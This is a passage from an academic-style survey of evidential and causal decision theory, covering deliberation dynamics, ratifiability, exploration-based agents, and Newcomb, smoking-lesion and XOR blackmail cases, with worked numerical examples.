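Huttegger changes a different part of the model. He keeps Skyrms's rule that the agent grows more confident of the better-looking option, which Khan calls the *adaptive dynamics*. But he no longer ties the gap between the conditional probabilities to the agent's confidence. The gap closes through a separate process, the *independence dynamics*, which represents the agent learning about its own inclinations:

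- While P(full | one box) is higher than P(full | two boxes), the first falls and the second rises. If it is lower, they move the other way.
- Once the two are equal, they stay equal.

The agent can therefore go on learning about itself when its confidence has stopped changing.

These conditions specify which way the probabilities move but not how fast, so a numerical example needs further assumptions. Suppose the agent starts undecided, with conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At each step, it doubles its odds of choosing whichever option currently looks better, and the gap between the conditional probabilities halves.

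| Steps taken | Credence in one-boxing | P(full given one box) | P(full given two boxes) | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.5125 | 0.4875 | $512,500 | $488,500 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.5008 | 0.4992 | $500,781 | $500,219 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | $500,391 | $500,609 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
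| 30 | 0.001 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Over the first ten steps, the agent becomes 99.9% sure that it will take one box, but by then taking both looks better by a little over $200. Its confidence in one-boxing then falls, and after 30 steps it is 99.9% sure that it will take both. With fixed conditional probabilities, it would also have been 99.9% sure of one-boxing after ten steps, but one-boxing would still have looked better by $799,000.

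Skyrms's agent would have stopped between the ninth and tenth steps, where the options are equally good. Huttegger sees no reason to stop there, because the act and the contents of the box are still correlated and the agent may have more to learn. Any further weakening of the correlation would make taking both boxes look better.

The agent starts to favour two-boxing once the gap falls below 0.001, even if some correlation remains. Getting there takes time, so an agent that had to act after nine steps would take one box. If the speed of each change depended on how much better one option looked, the agent would also move back towards two-boxing much more slowly than it had moved towards one-boxing, because one-boxing starts $799,000 ahead and two-boxing never leads by more than $1,000.

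The agent in this run ends up thinking that the box is as likely to be full as empty, but only because its two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. Huttegger also studies a version where they can vary separately. The agent still becomes certain of taking both boxes, but its final belief about the box depends on further assumptions. In one case, it ends up sure that the box is empty.

Huttegger doesn't think that deliberation always makes act and state independent. Deliberation can go in circles without producing information. The predictor may also know more about how the agent decides than the agent can find out by thinking. An agent who believes this isn't obviously irrational and may end up taking one box.

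Huttegger claims that EDT agrees with CDT in Newcomb's problem if the agent acts with *integrity*, meaning that its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it endorses. If an agent still sees a correlation between its choice and the prediction after full reflection, it must think that something else is influencing its choice. Huttegger considers this an uncomfortable position for any agent, including a causal agent, which takes both boxes anyway.

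The model describes how the gap closes but doesn't show that it must. The gap has to close only if the agent discovers the same facts that the predictor used. An agent that notices its early inclination has good reason to let the gap close if the predictor measured only that inclination, but not if the predictor foresaw how the whole deliberation would end. In the latter case, the agent can't assume at step 10 that the box is about as likely to be full if the agent changes its mind as if it doesn't, because the predictor would have foreseen the change. Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent then couldn't tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and Neal argues that it should therefore take one box under both theories.

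### When the starting point decides

Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, in a version where survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays in Damascus, and b the probability that he is in Aleppo given that it flees. Then

V(stay) = 10a

V(flee) = 9(1 − b) − b = 9 − 10b

The options are equally good when a + b = 0.9. Staying is better if the sum is higher, and fleeing is better if it is lower.

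In Newcomb's problem, the ranking depends on the *difference* between two conditional probabilities. The independence dynamics shrinks that difference, so the ranking is bound to change. Here the ranking depends on their *sum*. If the agent trusts its two starting probabilities equally, the natural way to bring them together is to move each toward the other by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. Khan calls this the shortest path.

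| Accuracy about those who stay | Accuracy about those who flee | a and b at the start | a and b at the end | Choice throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Stay |
| 99% | 85% | 0.01 and 0.85 | 0.43 and 0.43 | Flee |

When Death is 99% accurate about both choices, staying is ahead by 1 both at the start of deliberation (0.1 against −0.9) and at the end (5 against 4). The agent still chooses to stay, even though it has learned everything about its motives and its choice is no longer correlated with Death's prediction.

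In Death in Damascus, some versions of CDT have a causal agent settle on a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. Khan finds that an evidential agent following the shortest path reaches that result only if it starts there, with its conditional probabilities already adding up to 0.9. If the agent doesn't follow the shortest path, the two processes would have to run at exactly the right speeds, which Khan thinks looks forced. An evidential agent that watches its own deliberation can therefore choose as a causal agent does in Newcomb's problem but still differ from it in Death in Damascus. Khan's proofs cover problems with two acts and two states.

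### Learning from a tentative decision

Eells and Huttegger hope that self-knowledge will remove the correlation, but Neal thinks removing it spoils the example. By Neal's definition, nothing the agent knows while deliberating in a genuine Newcomb problem should change its probability that the predictor is right, given either choice. This includes what the agent knows about its own deliberation, such as that it feels an initial inclination towards taking one box or remembers one of Nozick's arguments for taking two.

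A tentative decision can violate this condition. Suppose everyone who faces the problem chooses at random. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but can't foresee the random result, so it predicts one box for everyone in the first group and two for everyone in the second. It is right about 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take two.

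Before an agent knows which group it belongs to, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. It then decides to take one box with probability 0.8. It can work out from this decision that the predictor expected one box and that the opaque box is full. If it then reconsiders, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. The decision has already given the agent all the evidence that its act would have provided, so EDT now favours taking both boxes.

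Most things that an agent notices about itself are less informative. Neal considers a predictor that sorts people into two equally common categories, using facts such as their education or brain size, and is right 70% of the time. The agent also knows something about itself that the predictor doesn't, such as whether it got a headache while deliberating, but has no idea how this relates to people's choices. If half of all people share this characteristic, the agent should still expect the predictor to be right about its choice 70% of the time. If only a fifth of people share it, that figure falls to about 56%, because the predictor's record mostly concerns other people. One-boxing is then worth about $562,000 and two-boxing $439,000, so EDT still recommends one-boxing.

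Neal thinks the biggest threat to a realistic Newcomb problem is private knowledge, including knowledge of one's own deliberations. Someone who thinks of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor relying on categories could have foreseen it. The predictor can reduce this risk by using narrow categories, within which the unusual thought may be common, or by keeping the categories secret.

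Ahmed, whom Neal cites with approval, says that a smoker who can feel the tickle isn't facing a real smoking lesion problem, since EDT and CDT agree about what the smoker should do. If so, the tickle defence shows that some examples fail to separate the theories, but not which theory is right when an example does separate them.

### If everyone follows EDT

Another objection to the smoking lesion, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a population of evidential agents wouldn't produce its statistics, since none of them would smoke. The statistics could come from people who choose in some other way, but then an agent that knows it follows EDT has reason to think the statistics don't apply to it.

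Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a forum post that tries to build the strongest version of the problem, accepts this objection and repairs the example. It replaces the smokers with two types of robot, produced in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, the others value it at −1 because of the expense, and both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

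| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this, but not which type they are. Each has one component that holds its beliefs and another that calculates the value of its options. The calculating component uses the robot's real utilities, but the believing component has no access to those utilities or to the calculation. A robot can therefore learn its type only from what it does, and never has a "tickle", or introspective evidence of its type, before it acts.

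Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each explores by smoking with a small probability ε. The robots that dislike smoking smoke only when they explore. Whether a smoke-lover should smoke depends on how often the other smoke-lovers do:

- If smoke-lovers also smoke only when they explore, smoking is no evidence of type. Smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 to a smoke-lover and abstaining −50, so they start to smoke.
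- If smoke-lovers smoke freely, nearly every smoker is a smoke-lover. Smoking is then worth about −90, while abstaining is never worth less than about −50, so they stop.

The equilibrium lies in between. Let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others, at a rate of kε. Since the types are equally common, a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover with probability k/(k + 1). Almost every robot abstains, so a robot that abstains is a smoke-lover with probability of about ½. A smoke-lover is indifferent when

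10 − 100 × k/(k + 1) = −50

This gives k/(k + 1) = 0.6, so k = 1.5. Smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as they would through exploration alone. The other robots have no reason to smoke, because smoking is worth −61 to them and abstaining −50. With an exploration rate of 1%, an evidential smoke-lover smokes 1.5% of the time and gets an average of 0.15 from it. A causal smoke-lover smokes nearly all the time and gets almost 10, and the hunter destroys the same robots in both cases.

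One commenter confirmed the result in a simulation and worked out what happens with other proportions. If smoke-lovers make up more than 90% of the robots, abstaining is also bad news, and they smoke much more. At 95%, they smoke about 53% of the time.

The repaired case avoids the objection because the two types of robot choose differently even though they all follow EDT. Demski admits the robots are badly designed, but thinks people may be somewhat like them in not knowing their own values. The robots' ignorance of their values also blocks the tickle defence. A robot that could see that its own calculation assigned 10 to smoking would know it was a smoke-lover. It would then compare −90 for smoking with −100 for not smoking, and smoke.

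### Treutlein's reply

In a comment on Demski's post, Johannes Treutlein argues that the same ignorance can also make CDT go wrong. In his version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking, but later falls ill and loses 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that will be destroyed and −90 to one that won't. The other robots value smoking at −100 whether or not they will be destroyed. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

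A causal smoke-lover gives equal credence to being either type, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that the other type would never smoke, so smoking would prove that it is a smoke-lover, and the hunter spares smoke-lovers. It therefore values smoking at 10, and smokes. Since it is in fact a smoke-lover, it does better than the causal agent.

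The evidential robot's success depends on what it expects smoke-lovers to do. Smoking looks better than abstaining only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers. If all robots explore at the same rate and smoke-lovers have so far smoked only when exploring, only 50% of smokers are smoke-lovers. Smoking is then worth −40 under EDT as well, so smoke-lovers never start choosing to smoke. Whether smoke-lovers smoke or abstain, the pattern sustains itself, as in the five-and-ten problem.

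Treutlein attributes the problem in both examples to an inconsistency. A smoke-loving robot thinks it may well be the other type, yet it values every outcome as a smoke-lover would. To be consistent, it would have to value the outcomes for each type using that type's utilities. In Demski's example, every robot would then value smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining at −50. All of them would smoke, including those that dislike it, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type.

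Another commenter defends the causal robot by comparing it to a person who finds a magic sword. The sword helps good people and curses evil ones, and the person doesn't know which they are. If most people are evil, it seems wise to leave the sword alone. Someone who felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it could infer that they were good, but the robots have no such feelings. On this view, the evidential robot wins in Treutlein's example by using information that leaks from its calculation into its choice.

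Demski called Treutlein's case an excellent example and proposed a rule to handle both problems. Under this rule, the robot would compare each act with its alternative while keeping the beliefs about its type that the act suggests. Treutlein showed that the rule can still make a smoke-lover abstain in Treutlein's version, and Demski conceded the point.

A commenter in the discussion also tested how much an agent must fail to know about itself before EDT goes wrong. The commenter imagined an agent that can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. As far as the agent knows, its chance of success is 50%, but it can give up 10 to run a calculation that will change this estimate to either 1% or 99%. Running the calculation first is worth 34.5, and attempting the mission without it is worth −450. The commenter worried that an evidential agent would skip the calculation.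 If the agent normally attempts the mission only after getting the answer 99%, then attempting it looks like evidence that the chance of success is 99%, which makes the attempt seem worth 89.

Demski replied that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including the fact that it hasn't yet run the calculation, so the relevant evidence comes from attempts made without calculating, which go badly. The commenter accepted that the example rested on a mistake, but thought it still showed roughly how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT lead to different choices.

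## What does an evidential agent choose if it already knows its decision or policy?

An agent that watches its own deliberation learns about its motives gradually. Another agent might already know what it has decided and be unsure only whether it will carry the decision out. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresaw that decision, then taking one box or two may give the agent no further evidence about what the opaque box holds, because it already knows the decision. Jeffrey based a test for EDT's recommendations on this idea in 1983. Demski later applied a similar idea to agents that know their own policy.

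### Jeffrey's test

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only *ratifiable* options, which still look best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on them. To test an option A:

1. Suppose that the agent has made a final decision to do A.
2. Allow a small chance that it will slip and do something else. Every act then has a positive probability on this supposition, so every act has a news value.
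3. Compare these news values. A is ratifiable if no other act has a higher one.

If D(A) is the final decision to do A, the condition is

V(A | D(A)) ≥ V(B | D(A)) for every alternative B

Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate about decisions but can't foresee slips.

| Supposed decision | P(box full) | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
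| Both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

Ordinary EDT compares the $990,000 in the first row with the $11,000 in the second. Jeffrey's test compares values only within a row. Within each row, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act the agent performs, so taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. The figures are the same whether the agent fails to carry out one decision in a hundred or one in a billion.

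Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* lists "conservative revisions" of EDT among the responses to Newcomb's problem. These revisions are meant to recommend taking both boxes while keeping the theory evidential, which was also the purpose of Jeffrey's test.

Some problems have no ratifiable option. *Back to ratificationism?* discusses two rules that add Jeffrey's requirement to CDT. One picks the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility, and the other picks the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility conditional on being chosen. The post objects that both rules often give no answer in the hard cases they were meant to settle. For the assassin who may have a brain lesion, for example, refraining is always worth 0, while shooting is worth −5 if she has decided to shoot and 7.5 if she has decided to refrain. She would regret either decision, so neither option is ratifiable.

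Tossing a coin doesn't help the assassin. Joyce points out that if the coin has no connection with the lesion, deciding to toss it leaves her credence in the lesion at 0.3. Shooting outright is then worth 4, which is more than any toss that might make her refrain. Joyce also considers a weaker requirement, under which an option the agent would regret is forbidden only if she has another she wouldn't regret. This allows the assassin to shoot or refrain. Skyrms thinks an agent that sees it has no ratifiable option may as well ignore ratifiability and choose whatever currently has the highest expected utility.

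### Slips that someone can foresee

Jeffrey's test favours two-boxing only if an agent's slips in carrying out a choice are unpredictable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought of a Prisoner's Dilemma between a prisoner and his clone in which slips are predictable. As *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes it, each prisoner thinks that he or the other might fail to carry out his choice, and that their tendencies to slip are highly correlated, though neither causes the other. A prisoner who knows his own decision can therefore still get evidence from his act about whether the other will slip.

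The prison terms in the textbook chapter let us calculate how much correlation matters. Let c be the chance that the clone slips given that the prisoner slips. Suppose that slips are otherwise very rare and that the prisoner and the clone make the same decision.

- If they have decided on silence, staying silent means about one year. Confessing by mistake means five years if the clone slips too and none if he doesn't, or 5c years on average. Silence is ratifiable if c is at least 0.2.
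- If they have decided to confess, confessing means about five years. Staying silent by mistake means one year if the clone slips too and eight if he doesn't, or 8 − 7c years on average. Confessing is ratifiable if c is at most 3/7, or about 0.43.

With independent slips, only confessing passes the test. With closely correlated slips, only silence does, and between 0.2 and 0.43 both pass.

Newcomb's problem changes in the same way if the predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent actually does, even when the agent slips and fails to act on its decision. Taking both boxes after deciding to take one then has an expected value of $11,000, and taking one box after deciding to take both has an expected value of $990,000. Only one-boxing is now ratifiable.

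Jeffrey accepted that ratifiability failed in certain cases, and later denied that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all, because the probabilities of outcomes given acts change during deliberation. He compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's endless staircase, which makes no sense as a whole even though each step does. He also applied his argument to two prisoners, Alma and Boris, who think alike. The writer Douglas Hofstadter had claimed that such prisoners should both stay silent, since they can expect to make the same choice, much as two bright children working on the same sum can expect to get the same answer. Jeffrey replied that Alma's probability that Boris will match her choice changes as she becomes surer of that choice.

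In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006), Joyce argues that the worries that led Jeffrey to give up on ratifiability weren't compelling. But Joyce also argues that the valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose CDT.

### Skyrms's reading

Skyrms gives a precise definition that makes this dependence on CDT easy to see. It needs a list of states K that the agent can't influence. The expected utility of an act B, on the supposition that the agent does A, is

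U(B | A) = Σₖ P(K | A) · u(B, K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. This definition conditions on the act itself instead of the final decision, so it doesn't mention slips. In Newcomb's problem, U(one box | one box) is $990,000 and U(both | one box) is $991,000, so one-boxing is again not ratifiable. This holds even if the predictor foresees slips, because U(both | one box) still uses the 0.99 probability of a full box given one-boxing.

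This avoids van Fraassen's objection but requires specifying which states the agent can't influence. Skyrms observes that anyone who can do this can apply CDT directly, without using ratifiability. The approach therefore does little to help an evidential theorist who wanted to avoid causal notions.

Ratifiability still has a use for CDT. Skyrms proves that if a chosen act stays ratifiable until the agent becomes certain of it, and the probabilities of the states given the acts change without jumps, then the act has the highest causal expected utility at the moment of choice. One might hope for more, namely that EDT and CDT always rank the options alike by that moment. Skyrms refutes this with a "nice demon" that rewards an agent for doing what it predicted:

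| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent is certain that the demon has predicted its act correctly, and at first gives act 1 a probability of 0.9. Under EDT, act 1 is worth 1 and act 2 is worth 2, and deliberation can't change these values. If the agent came to think that the demon might be wrong, a bettor could exploit the change by getting a bet on a wrong prediction from the agent for free beforehand and selling it back afterwards. Now suppose that the agent becomes certain of act 1. CDT then values act 1 at 1 and act 2 at 0, but the evidential values remain 1 and 2 as the agent approaches certainty. So EDT and CDT can disagree however confident the agent is of its choice, if its beliefs tie the prediction to the act itself.

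### An agent that is unsure only of its exploration

Demski's argument uses exploration instead of the slip. Suppose an evidential agent knows what it will normally do but not when it will explore. If it imagines departing from its normal policy, the only explanation is that it is exploring.

Two copies of this agent, which use different random numbers, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy does the opposite of its policy 1% of the time.

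| Known policy of both copies | Expected years if this copy stays silent | Expected years if it confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| Confess | 7.93 | 4.95 |

If the policy is silence, the other copy stays silent 99% of the time, whether or not this copy explores. Confessing therefore looks better by about a year, and the agent has a reason to change its policy. If the policy is to confess, confessing still looks better, so the agent has no reason to change. The two copies end up serving about five years each, when both could have served about one. If they used the *same* random numbers, they would always explore together. Each would expect one year given silence and five given confession, and would stay silent.

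The agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows its policy but not its random numbers. Demski explains both results by pointing to the common cause of the act and the prediction, which is the output of the agent's decision procedure. Ordinary EDT one-boxes because this common cause makes the act evidence about the prediction. An agent that already knows the output has conditioned on the common cause, so its act gives no further evidence about the prediction. Demski regards this as a very strong version of the tickle defence, which makes EDT agree with CDT except in extreme cases where the predictor is perfect.

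But the exceptions also include predictors that are far from perfect. Let q be the share of exploratory two-boxing that the predictor foresees, and suppose that it makes no other mistakes. An agent whose policy is to one-box values taking both boxes at $1,000,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000, which is less than $1,000,000 whenever q is above 0.001. So the agent has enough reason to keep one-boxing even if the predictor foresees only one exploratory act in 500.

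The argument also requires the agent to be extremely sure of its policy. Suppose it explores 1% of the time and gives a small credence d to having the opposite policy. If it takes both boxes, it may be exploring, or it may have been wrong about its policy. The second possibility matters because the predictor would have known the real policy and left the box empty.

| Credence that the policy is to one-box | P(policy is to two-box, given that it takes both) | Value of taking both | Value of taking one |
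|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 | $501,000 | $999,898 |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | $910,836 | $999,990 |
| 99.999% | 0.00099 | $1,000,011 | almost $1,000,000 |
| 100% | 0 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

An agent that is 99.9% sure of its policy still prefers one box by about $89,000. It prefers two boxes only when its doubt about its policy is below about one in 100,000, roughly a thousandth of its exploration rate. An agent that explores less often must be even more certain. The two prisoners need less certainty, since each will confess once they are more than about 99.7% sure that their shared policy is silence. An agent that can read its own program might reach these levels of certainty, but a person probably wouldn't reach them just by making up her mind.

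### The Law of Logical Causality

An evidential agent that knows its policy and a causal agent still disagree when the predictor foresees exploration. Demski proposes to remove the disagreement by changing the causal agent's model of the world. Under the *Law of Logical Causality*, if learning that an event happened would change the agent's probability for its own act, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the act.

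An agent might know that it will one-box except when it explores. If the predictor foresees exploration, learning that the opaque box is empty would make the agent think it was about to explore. This would change its probability of one-boxing, so by the law it must treat the box's contents as an effect of its choice, and CDT recommends one-boxing. If the predictor knows only the policy, the agent would learn nothing new about its act from the forecast, so the law doesn't apply and CDT recommends taking both boxes. In Death in Damascus, if Death foresees everything, then by the law the agent must treat Death's location as an effect of its choice, so a causal agent has no reason to pay for a pointless journey.

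The law still allows some things to count as causes of an agent's act. In Demski's example of the robots that may love smoking, a robot that knew its own decision would learn nothing about its act from finding out its type. Its type can therefore still count as a cause, and the robot can smoke. Demski grants that a lesion that interfered with the act after the decision, like a trembling hand, might have to count as an effect.

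That concession is awkward because a cosmic ray works this way. Learning that a ray had struck would change the agent's probability of taking the $100, so under the law, the ray is an effect of taking it. A causal agent that followed the law would make the same mistake as the evidential agent and avoid the $100 bill for fear of causing a ray.

A commenter raised a related difficulty about the troll that may destroy a bridge as an agent crosses. In one version, the troll does so only if the arithmetic the agent reasons with is inconsistent. The agent thinks its probability of crossing depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, so under the law it must treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of crossing. It may then refuse to cross a safe bridge because it thinks crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski agreed that the law has this consequence and that it seems to cause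 problems for the agent, but suspected that the case is outside the range where the law is justified. Demski also said the whole proposal badly needs formal work.

### Learning to take both boxes

An agent can also end up in this position by learning from its exploration, without reading its own program. Garrabrant describes such an agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. It gets its estimates from a betting market of the kind described earlier, and it faces a predictor that uses the same market. The agent earns a little for taking a $10 bill and much more if the predictor expects it to take a $5 bill.

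The same thing happens with Newcomb's payoffs. Suppose the agent plays every day, and the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the market makes one-boxing more likely than two-boxing.

| What the agent usually does | Usual payoff | Payoff when it explores the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $0 |

1. At first the agent nearly always takes one box, and the box is full every day.
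2. Once in a while it explores by taking both. The predictor, which can't tell when this will happen, has filled the box as usual, so the agent gets $1,001,000.
3. The agent's records now favour two-boxing by $1,000, so it starts to take both boxes more often.
4. The market notices, the predictor expects two-boxing, and the box is empty from then on.
5. When the agent now explores by taking one box, it gets nothing. Its records still favour two-boxing by $1,000.

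The agent ends up with about $1,000 a day instead of $1,000,000. It is right about each single day, since taking both boxes that day would have earned it $1,000 more. But it never learns that the predictor responded to its change of habit, because it treats the market's forecast as a fixed fact about the day.

Garrabrant attributes the problem to the agent having two ways of taking an action, judging it best or exploring, which can differ in how predictable they are. The agent wants to know what happens when it judges two-boxing best, but its evidence comes from days when it explored. For the same reason, it defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. A much more powerful predictor that could foresee the exploration would reward exploratory one-boxing and punish exploratory two-boxing, so the agent would learn to take one box.

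Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove a more general result. They study agents that learn the average reward of each act and mostly take the act with the highest estimate, in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its acts. If such an agent's estimates become accurate, it takes lower-rated acts ever more rarely, and its policy converges, then the policy it converges to must be *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every act the policy selects is among the best acts for an agent with that policy.

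In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with the same probability that the agent one-boxes, and the other box holds 5. An agent that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so it does best by always one-boxing, which earns 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it earns 5.

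The theorem covers only agents whose policies settle, and some never do. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes its top-rated act can't adopt that policy, so it never settles. The theorem also depends on continued exploration. For an agent that stops exploring, Bell and colleagues can show only that all the acts it keeps taking are equally good. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this condition, including always one-boxing. So exploring forever solves the five-and-ten problem, but it also prevents an agent from settling on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

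The answer again depends on what the predictor tracks. As Bell and colleagues note, in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. That is an ordinary learning problem in which one-boxing pays more. They think their version is more realistic for computer programs, which can use random numbers that an outsider can't guess, even after reading the source code and learning the probabilities.

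They also give an everyday example in which a company wants to know how cautiously its self-driving cars should behave. It randomly has each car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, and the careful days turn out better. The company then makes all its cars drive carefully all the time. Once other drivers learn this, they start cutting the cars off, and journeys take much longer than on the careful days of the experiment.

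An agent can avoid the trap by evaluating whole policies instead of single acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does something similar. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold $10 and the other box holds $1. With a predictor that is 90% accurate, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. The agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is when one-boxing earns more on average.

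The agent in this experiment knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn. It is designed to guard against the worst case when it lacks probabilities, but here it has all of them. Aryal and colleagues therefore show that comparing policies leads to one-boxing, but they do not show that an agent could learn this from experience.

### A fault or a correction?

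Whether an agent should mind losing these correlations depends partly on one's view of Newcomb's problem. In 1983, Jeffrey wanted EDT to recommend taking both boxes, so he wanted this loss. Blackmail provides an argument for losing the correlations that doesn't rely on Newcomb's problem. Soares and Levinstein call the termite letter case XOR blackmail, and prefer it to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence doesn't work on it. The letter comes only if the agent has termites or will pay, but not both. In their version, termites would cost the agent $1,000,000 and the blackmailer asks for $1,000.

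Knowing its policy helps the agent, as long as the blackmailer foresees policies but not exploration. If the agent knows it refuses, the letter means it has termites, and paying would only cost it another $1,000. If it knows it pays, the letter means it has no termites, and refusing would save it $1,000. So refusing is better either way. Refusing is also the better policy from the start, because the agent has termites just as often under either policy and never pays a blackmailer if it refuses. But if the blackmailer can foresee exploration too, paying is again evidence that there are no termites, and the agent pays.

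However, the agent loses in the other two problems. The table assumes that predictors know the agent's policy but not its random numbers, and that copies explore independently.

| | EDT, policy unknown | EDT, policy known | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Silence | Confession | Silence |
| XOR blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

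Someone choosing a policy before any of the predictions were made would choose the last column. Soares and Levinstein, who defend functional decision theory, conclude that a good theory should take some correlations into account and ignore others, and that EDT cannot distinguish between them. An evidential agent that knows its policy ignores all three correlations.

Causal decision theorists don't accept that the payoffs settle which choice is rational. They usually reply that a predictor who rewards one-boxers is rewarding irrationality, and that a rational agent can do nothing about that. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn reports having believed this for decades before coming to find it self-pitying. Spohn now thinks that even a causal agent should take one box, because the decision can itself be the common cause of the act and the prediction. On the tickle defence, something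 earlier causes both the decision and the prediction, and the agent takes its decision as a known fact. On Spohn's account, the agent is still deciding, and should count the prediction among the effects of its decision.

Spohn's clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next day. A brain scan will check the intention, and the money doesn't depend on drinking. By the next day there is no reason to drink, so it seems hard to form the intention sincerely. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so a rational person decides to drink, gets the money and drinks. This answer is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, where the agent may first hear of the boxes after the prediction. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along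 without thinking about it, but concedes that this may be the weak part of the account.

Garrabrant gives a reason for the agent itself to see the loss as a fault. In a second problem, the agent learns the result of a fair coin toss and then chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the coin lands heads, the agent also gets a large reward, but only if a powerful predictor, which doesn't see the coin, expects that the agent would have taken the $5 after tails. The agent always takes the $10 and never gets the reward, because after heads it can no longer affect what it would have done after tails, and after tails there is no reward to gain. If the reward is $1,000, a policy of taking the $5 after tails would cost the agent an average of $2.50 per toss and earn it $500, so before the toss it would want to bind itself to that policy. For Garrabrant, it counts against a decision theory if an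 agent following it would prefer to follow another. Garrabrant compares the case to poker, where a player sometimes bets on a weak hand so that her bets reveal less when her hand is strong.

An evidential agent could try to avoid these problems by conditioning on its policy instead of its act, just as it could avoid the cosmic ray trap by conditioning on its decision. But if it is certain of its policy, every other policy has probability zero, so the expected values conditional on those policies are undefined. Ordinary exploration doesn't provide these values, because it varies the agent's acts while its policy stays the same. The agent would have to follow a different policy until predictors came to expect it, just as the car company would have to let its cars drive aggressively until other drivers noticed.
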